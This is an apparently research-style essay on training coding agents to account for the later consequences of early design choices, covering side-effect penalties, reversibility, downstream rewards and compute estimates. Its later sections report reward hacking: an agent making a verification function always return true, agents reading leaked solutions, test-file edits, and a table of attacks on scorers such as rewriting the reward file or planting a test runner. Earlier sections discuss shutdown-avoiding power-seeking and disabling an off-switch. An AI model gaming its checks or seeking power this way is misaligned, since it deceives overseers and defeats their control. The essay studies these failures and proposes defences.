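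Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step, so that the agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. This comparison misses delayed effects unless the agent also looks ahead. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. To account for the vase breaking, the method simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing further, both after dropping the vase and after not dropping it.

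The door example in the 2020 paper shows that even a method that looks ahead can fail. An agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The method penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent is about to close the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

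An amount without a currency is much like that open door. Until the export ships, an agent could still add the currency and avoid most of the later work, but a method that evaluates only the latest action would not reward it for doing so.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the current state with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Because this comparison can also give the agent a reason to undo useful work, they suggest giving the task reward for as long as the vase is safe, instead of for rescuing it. A company could similarly reward an agent for each month of correct bills.

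Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a comparison with doing nothing makes spilled coffee look irrelevant. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a migration leaves two columns that may soon disagree.

### Learning which actions are reversible

Other researchers tried to have agents learn from experience which actions they can undo. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) aimed to let simulated robots practise without a person resetting the environment after each attempt. It trained one policy, or rule for choosing actions, to do the task and another to restore the starting conditions.

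The second policy also learned to estimate how likely it was to succeed. The system checked this estimate before the robot carried out each action. If the estimate was too low, the system cancelled the action and began restoring the initial conditions. In a small gridworld, a stricter threshold reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many resets as with ordinary training. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and ended up performing better because it spent less time stuck.

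*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates whether an action is reversible from the order of events. A neural network learns to predict which of two observations from the agent's past came first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, breaking it is probably irreversible. If the agent sometimes moves from left to right and sometimes from right to left, that movement is probably reversible.

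One method estimates how reversible an action is from how often the state before it also comes after the state it leads to. This estimate provably limits the agent's chance of returning. If an action takes the agent from state A to state B, and A comes after B in only 5% of the pairs that contain both, the agent has at most a 10% chance of returning to A under its current behavior. One version of the method subtracted reward for actions that seemed hard to reverse, and a stricter version rejected those actions and chose again. In simple tasks, the agents learned to avoid failures and side effects completely. The method also helped with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can make the level unsolvable.

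The order of events can also reflect habit. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network may classify the move as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduced this risk by making the agent vary its behaviour, but that would be harder to do in a software project. Tables gain rows, version numbers rise and files get longer, so the network would detect a clear order in many changes that are easy to undo.

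Later work keeps the idea but estimates reversibility differently. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and uses it to decide when an agent should call for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a short, fixed time ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It estimates reversibility as the agent learns and adds a way to roll back mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests how well agents learn without resets.

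Researchers have mostly used these ideas to check the actions of language-model agents rather than to train the models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility formula by replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker models that review each proposed action. Kang and colleagues name the reset policies and the prediction of order as forerunners of their reversibility score, which uses hand-written rules instead of learning. Both systems judge an action when the agent proposes it, before it becomes harder to reverse.

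### The currency field on the first day

We can apply relative reachability to the invoicing service by treating each hour of work as a step and setting *γ* to 0.99 per hour. The state to reach is one in which every invoice has a currency. In the earlier estimates, reaching it from a design that stores only the bare amount took 3 hours in the first month and 260 hours after a year. With a currency column, it took 1 hour in the first month and 10 hours after a year.

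| Time of the change | Reachability with a currency column | Reachability from the bare amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Month 12 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

The agent chooses on the first day, when the loss is 0.02, but after a year the loss is about forty times as large. Averaging over all the other states the service could be in would make the first-day loss even smaller.

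Even the penalty of 0.02 depends on a generous baseline, because it compares the bare amount with a better design. If the baseline is doing nothing, the company has no invoicing service, so the bare table brings it closer to a service with currencies and the penalty is zero.

Looking ahead helps only if the simulation includes other people. In the gridworld, the belt moves by itself and the simulator models its motion. If a researcher simulates a year of inactivity in a copy of the invoicing project, the table stays empty, because nobody in the simulation has billed a client in Toronto, downloaded a file or written a script that reads the third column.

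A forward model, meaning a program that predicts what follows from an action, would have to predict at least four things:

- what data will arrive, including the occasional invoice that doesn't fit
- which programs and people will come to rely on the field, when, and on which of its behaviours
- which changes the company will want, and how likely each one is
- how much work each change will take by then, including work by outsiders.

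With those predictions, the penalty for the bare amount would be the expected extra work, which was nearly 15 hours in the earlier example.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a planner that considers future tasks as well as the current one. In one example, a robot has to put one block in a red area and move another out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task moves the second block to a blue area, which the robot then has to clear for the next task. The anticipatory planner moves it to a white area instead, which takes slightly more work now but saves a later move. It can estimate how much work future tasks will take because they come from a known set. Nobody has such a set for a new piece of software, and the people who ran the Dutch Customs system could not predict most of its changes.

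Parts of the forward model may be learnable from public code histories, which record how many files came to use a column or a function. A model could be trained on them to predict how far a choice will spread within a project, and researchers could check its predictions. Those histories contain almost nothing about customers' private scripts. Training could avoid some of this guesswork by running later tasks and rewarding the earlier work for how they turn out.

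The weights on future tasks matter as much as the predictions. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal the same weight in their experiments. With equal weights, a software agent would earn as large a bonus for preparing for a feature that no customer will ever want as for preparing to support a second currency. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would help only if the people giving it could tell likely requests from unlikely ones.

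A penalty that is too large can also stop useful work. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents never reached the goal once *λ* was above 1, because reaching it ended the simulation and, with it, their chance to achieve any other goal. Publishing an export always gives up some freedom to change it, so an agent with too large a penalty could keep improving the draft and never release it.

### Whose options the reward counts

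The formulas measure what the agent itself can still do, which raises a safety problem. A coding agent has more options if it has the administrator's password, and it can change an export more freely while no customer has downloaded it. If its reward grows with its own options, it gains by keeping the password and by making the export hard to find.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common such incentives are. It defines an agent's power in a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best result the agent could achieve from there. The average leaves out the current state's reward, because the agent can't affect it. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end can expect ½ per step. An agent that can settle in either of two states can expect ⅔, because it picks the better one.

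"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If four different rewards are assigned to these states at random, the highest is on the right in three cases out of four. Being shut down is usually a single final state, while staying active leaves many others within reach, so for most reward functions the best long-run policy avoids shutdown.

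The theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments, but trained models are rarely optimal. Designers also don't choose rewards at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many agents that aren't optimal, but it doesn't show that any particular coding agent seeks power. Still, if ordinary rewards already tend to favour keeping control, adding a bonus for it would be unwise.

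The objection applies less to some of these methods than to others. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in the agent's abilities, so it would penalize the agent for taking a password. That protection depends on looking ahead, though, and an agent using a simpler version without lookahead disabled the off-switch. When the future-task reward uses doing nothing as its baseline, it gives no extra reward for options the agent wouldn't otherwise have had, at least in environments without randomness. It doesn't penalize acquiring them either, so an agent that needs the password for its current task may still take it.

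A more direct reply is to count the options of users and maintainers instead of the agent's. For the invoicing service, the future tasks would be requests the company might make, and *N*<sub>*i*</sub> would be the hours a maintainer would need to complete each one with the code, the notes and ordinary permissions. An agent that kept the password to itself or left the design undocumented would lower its own reward. Turner and colleagues cite work that gives this approach some support. In that work, agents that increased a person's control over the environment behaved helpfully, and agents that reduced it behaved like opponents.

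The designers would still have to decide how to weigh different people's options. A fixed export format lets customers build whatever they like on it, but the company can no longer improve the format. The agent can't maximize both the customers' options and the company's, and a reward that counted only the company's would favour an export that changes without warning.

An agent that maximizes people's options could protect those options against people's own decisions. If a company decides to delete ten years of old invoices, it will have fewer options afterward, so the agent has a reason to obstruct the deletion. Measuring the loss against what would have happened without the agent removes that reason, because the company would have deleted the invoices anyway.

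## Training agents on the later consequences of their work

Penalizing an agent for losing future options requires forecasting who will come to rely on a choice. Training could replace part of that forecast with observation. The agent's project would continue after the first task, and the reward for the early work would depend on how the later tasks turned out. Researchers have tried such a *downstream reward* on assistants that handle e-mail and calendars, but apparently not yet on agents that design schemas or APIs.

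### Where the reward stops

Coding agents usually train on one task at a time. In a typical setup, described in *Li²SAO* (2026), the agent reads a problem report and writes a patch. A scoring program then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository at its starting commit and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the patch fixes the problem and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise. The *episode*, the stretch of work that a reward covers, ends there. The next task starts from its own snapshot, so problems that the patch would cause months later don't affect any reward.

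Many training methods generate several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at the invoicing service all pass, four with a currency column and four without. All eight score 1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing about whether to include the column. Now suppose one of the attempts with the column fails because of a typing error. The group's average falls to 0.875. The four attempts without the column still score 1, while the four with it average 0.75, so training would slightly favour leaving the column out.

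Costs inside an episode can also lose most of their weight. Some methods multiply a reward that arrives *n* steps later by *γ*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *γ* is a discount factor. With *γ* at 0.99, a cost 200 steps away keeps 13% of its weight, and a cost 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%. An agent can take 200 steps in an afternoon, but the company would still give a cost a year away 91% of its full weight at the 10% annual discount rate used in the earlier calculations.

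Other methods give every action in an attempt the same final reward. This avoids discounting but doesn't show the agent which of its many actions mattered. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a more specific signal by running the tests after each action that changes a file. An action gains credit if it fixes tests and loses credit if it breaks them. Earlier actions receive a smaller share, which shrinks by a tenth with each step back. This helps with mistakes that an existing test can detect, but when an agent leaves out a currency, no test result changes at the time.

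*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and sorts their rewards into five types: whether the program runs correctly, how closely it resembles a reference, how well it ranks search results, how much code its tests reach, and which output a person or model prefers. None of these measures how later work on the program goes.

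### Rewarding the quality of the code

Designers could instead reward properties they expect to make later work easier. This takes much less computation than running the later work, because an automatic checker can score a program in seconds.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tried rewarding quality alone in early experiments. The model learned to submit empty code or comments, which contain no faults for a checker to find. They then combined quality with test results:

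reward = *α* × quality + (1 − *α*) × share of tests passed.

Quality is 1 if the checker finds no fault and 0 if it finds any. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

The combined reward worked much better, but the weights can still rank programs oddly. If *α* is 0.5, a program that passes 60% of its tests and has no detected faults scores 0.8, while one that passes every test but lacks one type annotation (a label stating what kind of data a function returns) scores only 0.5. Masud and colleagues describe a safer method from other work, which gives the model the extra reward only if its code already runs correctly.

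Yao and colleagues checked maintainability with MyPy, a tool that looks for missing or inconsistent types in Python code. It would accept an invoice amount declared as a decimal number, with or without a currency.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Of the 124 that used training, only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests and code analysis. Kadam compared the trained models with the untrained ones, in both cases generating four programs and keeping the one that a ranking program ranked highest.

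Training removed a further 6.3 to 6.7 maintainability issues per thousand lines, as counted by a code analyzer. But the models had mostly learned to avoid what analyzers count, and other measures hardly changed. An AI judge's scores changed by at most 0.17 on a five-point scale, and people's ratings rose by 0.07, well within the margin of error.

Adding tests to the reward doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent can exploit them. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return "true". Such code can receive the full score for correctness and still be useless to the next programmer.

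### Complexity feedback while the agent works

An agent can also receive quality measurements without training. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had a program measure each function an agent had just changed. If the function had more than six independent routes through it, the agent received a short message with the function's name and a request to simplify it before continuing. A control group received the same general instructions at the same points, but no measurements.

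The feedback nearly eliminated structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in already complicated functions. The figures below are for SlopCodeBench.

| Model | Erosion with a reminder only | Erosion with complexity feedback |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |

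For Haiku, the reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.383 compared with no message, and adding the measurements lowered it by another 0.045.

Chapados and colleagues then checked how the agents had achieved such low scores. Because splitting a function is enough on its own to lower erosion, they took every eligible function that was called from only one place, merged it back into its caller in both groups, and measured again. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8 to 18% of the difference between the groups remained on SlopCodeBench. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, 3 to 46% remained.

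Some of the simplification was real. Total branching fell by 14 to 21% for those three models on SlopCodeBench. On Commit0, it fell by 16% for Luna but changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM. Splitting a long function can also be good practice, so the simplification that disappears after merging may still be useful.

The feedback did not make the programs detectably more correct. When agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage, the average share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench fell by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs, but showing this would require a longer benchmark. Until that benefit is shown, rewarding low erosion in training would be risky, because agents responded to feedback alone largely by splitting functions, and a reward would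 give them a stronger reason to do so.

### Scripts that carry old assumptions forward

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the most developed attempt to reward agents for the later consequences of their work. It studies what happens when an agent works through many unrelated tasks in one session, keeping its conversation and files. One set of tasks came from GAIA2, which tests personal assistants in a simulated smartphone with e-mail, messages, a calendar and contacts.

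In one session, an agent wrote a script to search the contacts that fetched ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and later tasks reused it with no warning that it would cut off a longer contact list. Across 1,574 runs that used scripts of this kind, those with a fixed stopping point succeeded 77.2% of the time, and those that checked whether they had fetched everything succeeded 86.7% of the time. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap. The mechanism is the same as in the example of the bare invoice amount, but on a much shorter timescale.

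Performance in a continuing session varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored close to what they did when each task started in a new session, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average. On coding tasks, DeepSeek also edited existing test files 542 times in continuing sessions, compared with 56 times in separate ones.

### How Seq-RL works

Froger and colleagues' training method, *Seq-RL*, gives a model practice at working in the middle of a long session. They used it to train Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on assistant tasks that people had written and checked.

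1. The untrained model works through a series of tasks until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The system saves the conversation, the files and the state of the simulated phone.
2. This history is frozen. The model reads it but isn't trained on it. Only about a quarter of the tasks in these histories succeeded, so they contain plenty of mistakes to work around.
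3. From each saved point, the model makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, with no reset between them.
4. Each task gets a local reward for its own result and a share of the rewards from the tasks after it.

The local reward is

*r* = 0.85 × *y* + 0.15 × *F*<sub>2</sub>,

where *y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. *F*<sub>2</sub> gives partial credit for correct changes. If *p* is the number of correct actions divided by the correct and harmful ones together, and *q* is the share of the required actions that the agent carried out, then

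*F*<sub>2</sub> = 5*pq* / (4*p* + *q*).

Suppose a task requires moving four meetings, and the agent moves three correctly and wrongly cancels another. Both *p* and *q* are 0.75, so *F*<sub>2</sub> is 0.75. The task failed, so its local reward is about 0.11.

The reward used in training is then

*R*<sub>*i*</sub> = 0.85 × *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + 0.15 × (average local reward of all later tasks in the six),

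and the last task gets only its local reward. Everything the model wrote during task *i* receives *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, less an average over all the attempts from the same saved point.

Suppose the first task succeeds with a script that stops at 130 contacts, and the later tasks average 0.4 because of it. The first task earns 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. With a script that checks for completeness, and later tasks that all succeed, it earns 1, which is 0.09 more. The first task's own result still counts most, because the task earns 0.85 if it succeeds and every later task fails, but only 0.15 if it fails and every later task succeeds.

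### What Seq-RL achieved

Froger and colleagues tested the trained models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, although the training had included no software tasks. They compared Seq-RL with versions that left out parts of it. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | Separate sessions | One continuing session | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
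| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Six tasks without a long history | 47.6 | 36.9 | 10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 |

Seq-RL cut the gap to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for training on single tasks. In continuing sessions, the Seq-RL model also spent more turns on testing, with 2.7 per task, up from about 1.1 for the original model.

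Most of the improvement came from the long history. Training on single tasks after such a history, with no downstream reward, closed the gap almost as much as the full method did. The full method's clearer advantage over that version was that it used 21 to 41% fewer output tokens.

Removing only the downstream reward lowered the score in continuing sessions from 42.0% to 39.1%. Scores on the two sets of GAIA2 tasks also fell, by 2.4 and 1.7 points. But the uncertainty on each score is larger than the drop, and Froger and colleagues call the results limited evidence. Single tasks after a long history scored 41.3% without any downstream reward, so differences of two or three points can easily have other causes.

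Seq-RL also doesn't train agents on the choices that make software hard to change. Before every SWE-Bench Pro task, the system replaces the repository with the version from that task's starting commit. The agent keeps its conversation and its own scripts, but it never has to work with a table or an API it designed in an earlier task. The GAIA2 tasks keep the state of the simulated phone, so a wrongly deleted contact stays deleted, but none of them involve building software on top of that state.

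### What later coding tasks would teach

If the code carried over to later tasks, a downstream reward would reinforce whatever makes those tasks succeed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available indication of what that would be. The researchers took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of the agents' own.

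Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers' code. Two-thirds of the projects they had worked on already failed a test from an earlier change. When an agent's code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well building on that code as on the developers' code. They did an estimated 2.7 points better on the agent's code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

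A downstream reward based on tasks like these would mainly teach agents to get the current change right. That is useful, but better tests could teach it directly. However, Patel and colleagues still found a disadvantage after requiring the agent's code to pass the old tests. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring, which suggests that structure matters more when the later task reorganises the code.

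In both experiments, early choices have little time to become hard to reverse. Pan and colleagues' sequences have three steps, the typical developer patch changes 17 lines, and no customers hold exported files. To train agents to foresee the consequences of a schema, designers would have to choose later tasks that depend on it and supply the data and outside programs that make it hard to change.

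### The parts that exist already

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark that could be used for such training. It contains 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on one codebase. In one chain, an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then updates it through version 5.5. The agent keeps its own code throughout, and every step has its own score, even after an earlier step has failed. Zeng and colleagues built the benchmark to evaluate agents, and the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of its runs. A weaker model in training would often earn no reward for a step, though easier chains could fix that.

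Running several futures from one decision also requires an efficient way to copy a project in the middle of an agent's work. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and the whole disk after every turn, storing only what changed. After a failed attempt, the trained model itself chooses a promising earlier point, and the system continues from there. With Qwen3.8-27B, this raised the share of problems solved on one difficult benchmark from 62.7% to 84.3%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary training. Each training step also took 39.5% less time.

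All the branches in SPROUT lead to the same task, but the same snapshots could lead to different later requests. Each branch would have to restart its database from the files on disk, though, because the system doesn't allow programs to keep running between turns.

*CODESKILL* (2026) describes a model trained to write short pieces of advice, called skills, based on earlier coding attempts. A separate coding model, which doesn't change during training, attempts tasks with that advice, and its results are part of the first model's reward. A similar method could train an agent to write decision records that a later agent can use.

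### A reward over several futures

Combining these parts is still a proposal. An agent would receive an ordinary first request, such as the invoicing service, and complete it. The system would then play out several futures on copies of the finished project, as in the branching test described earlier. The first agent would then earn

pass × (1 − *w* × average later cost),

where pass is 1 if today's tests succeed and 0 otherwise, and *w* converts hours of work into reward. The cost should include any extra work on the first day, and a cap should keep a working program from ever scoring below a broken one.

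With the figures from the Toronto example, the bare number leads to 19 hours of later work on average, and the flexible design leads to 5. If *w* is 0.01 per hour, their rewards are 0.81 and 0.95. If four of eight passing attempts use each design, the flexible ones score 0.07 above the group's average and the bare ones 0.07 below, whereas ordinary training gives all eight the same reward.

If the list of futures is long, the system has to draw a few at random, and it should test every attempt in the group against the same ones. The random draw can still reverse the result. If the chance of a second currency is 30%, then about a quarter of the time none of four random futures will include one, and the bare number will usually win. These errors average out over many projects, but they slow the learning.

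Training would take less computation if a second model learned to predict the average later effort from the project and the choice. Researchers would train this model on a few thousand decisions they had played out, and the agent could then practise on many more, with one prediction for each. As with structural checks, researchers would need to keep playing out some of the agent's newest decisions and retraining the predictor on the results.

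### The compute for a small case

Seq-RL gives a rough basis for estimating compute. It ran about 1,600 histories, with eight attempts at six tasks each, and repeated this three times, for a total of about 230,000 task runs. Training took about 25,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 0.11 GPU-hours per task run, including the updates to the model.

A small experiment on early software decisions might use 200 projects, with eight attempts at each, four futures per attempt and three later requests per future.

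| Part of one training pass | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 200 × 8 | 1,600 |
| Later requests | 200 × 8 × 4 × 3 | 19,200 |
| Total | | 20,800 |

The model that Froger and colleagues trained wrote two to three times as much text for a programming task as for an assistant task. If each task here takes three times the compute of an assistant task, or about 0.33 GPU-hours, three passes would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than Seq-RL. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $60,000.

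The later requests account for over 90% of the tasks, so the easiest way to reduce the total is to avoid repeating them. If the eight attempts at a project contain only two different designs, the system can run the later requests on one example of each, which reduces 19,200 later tasks to 4,800. Somebody would have to check that the attempts grouped together are alike in the ways that matter for the later requests.

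Larger requests would change the estimate considerably. Zeng and colleagues allow two to four hours for each step of their benchmark. If each of the 20,800 tasks took two hours, 200 agents working at once would need almost nine days for one pass.

### Noise and hindsight

A later task can fail for many reasons unrelated to the early choice. Suppose two designs have later success rates near 50% that differ by 5.6 points, the average difference Pan and colleagues found. Researchers would need about 1,250 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a missing currency lowered the success rate from 70% to 30%, they would need only about 20 runs of each. Training averages over many decisions, so it doesn't have to determine the better option for each one separately, but it should start with choices that have large consequences.

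Branching the project just before the choice would also reduce the noise, and training could then attribute the difference in cost between the branches to that choice alone. Seq-RL instead gives the same reward to everything the model writes during a task, including steps that had no effect.

SPROUT's way of choosing new branches would need to change here. When all attempts at a task fail, the model reviews them with feedback from the hidden tests and writes a better first action. It then learns to take such actions without seeing the feedback. This works when the agent could have worked out the better action from the task itself. But a reviewer shown that the company later billed in euros could teach the agent to add a currency to projects that gave no sign of needing one. The reviewer should see only what the first agent could have seen, along with a list of possible futures rather than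 the one that happened.

### Learning the futures instead of the judgment

An agent trained on a hundred projects that all gain a second currency will learn to add currency columns. It might also add them to loyalty points and parcel weights, and still neglect time zones. To detect this, researchers could train the agent on changes involving money and text encoding, then test it on changes involving identifiers and deletion policies. If it improves only on the kinds of change it practised, it has memorized a checklist. That result would be disappointing but still useful, because a checklist would have prevented several of the failures described earlier.

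If every training project continues to grow, the agent will probably learn to over-engineer. Without cancelled products and one-week demos, it would rarely see a precaution go to waste. Designers will be tempted to leave those projects out, since the agent learns little about changing code from a future in which nothing happens. They can instead include fewer of them than occur in practice and correct the weights. For example, if half the training futures contain a change that really happens 5% of the time, each of those futures should count one-tenth as much, and each uneventful future 1.9 times as much.

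The agent could also earn reward by building features before anyone asks for them. Pan and colleagues had to separate out later tasks that an agent's earlier changes had already solved. In training, such a task would appear to take very little work, so the reward would favour agents that guess features and add them early. It helps to penalise the extra work on the first day and any unused code that later agents have to read.

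### Gaming the later tasks

When several tasks share files, one successful trick can affect all their scores. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a misconfigured container left the project's later history visible. During the early tasks, the agents discovered that they could look up the official solutions, and they solved every problem from the third task onwards. The same fault caused no cheating when every task began in a fresh session, because each reset erased the discovery.

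Zeng and colleagues deliberately attacked early versions of their own scoring programs and found several ways through.

| Attack | Result | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A background process rewrites the reward file | The step passes | Send the score through a channel the agent can't write to |
| A planted test runner reports that every test passed | The step passes | Make the scorer load its own test runner first |
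| A cache returns stored answers to repeated inputs | A 194-fold speed-up, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution | Change the inputs on every timed call |

A downstream reward would give an agent a stronger incentive to plant a test runner, since it could install one during the first task and collect reward for all the later ones. The scorer should rebuild the program from source in a separate environment. Researchers should use later agents from a different model family, which would also make it harder for an agent to earn reward with notes or conventions that only its own model can interpret.

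Some tricks would break no rule. For example, an agent could keep a full copy of every message and customer record in case a future request needs one. This would make almost any migration easier, so later tasks would go well and the reward would rise. But the company would be storing years of personal data that it has no reason to keep. The agent would learn to avoid this only if the futures used in training included a customer who asks for that data to be deleted.
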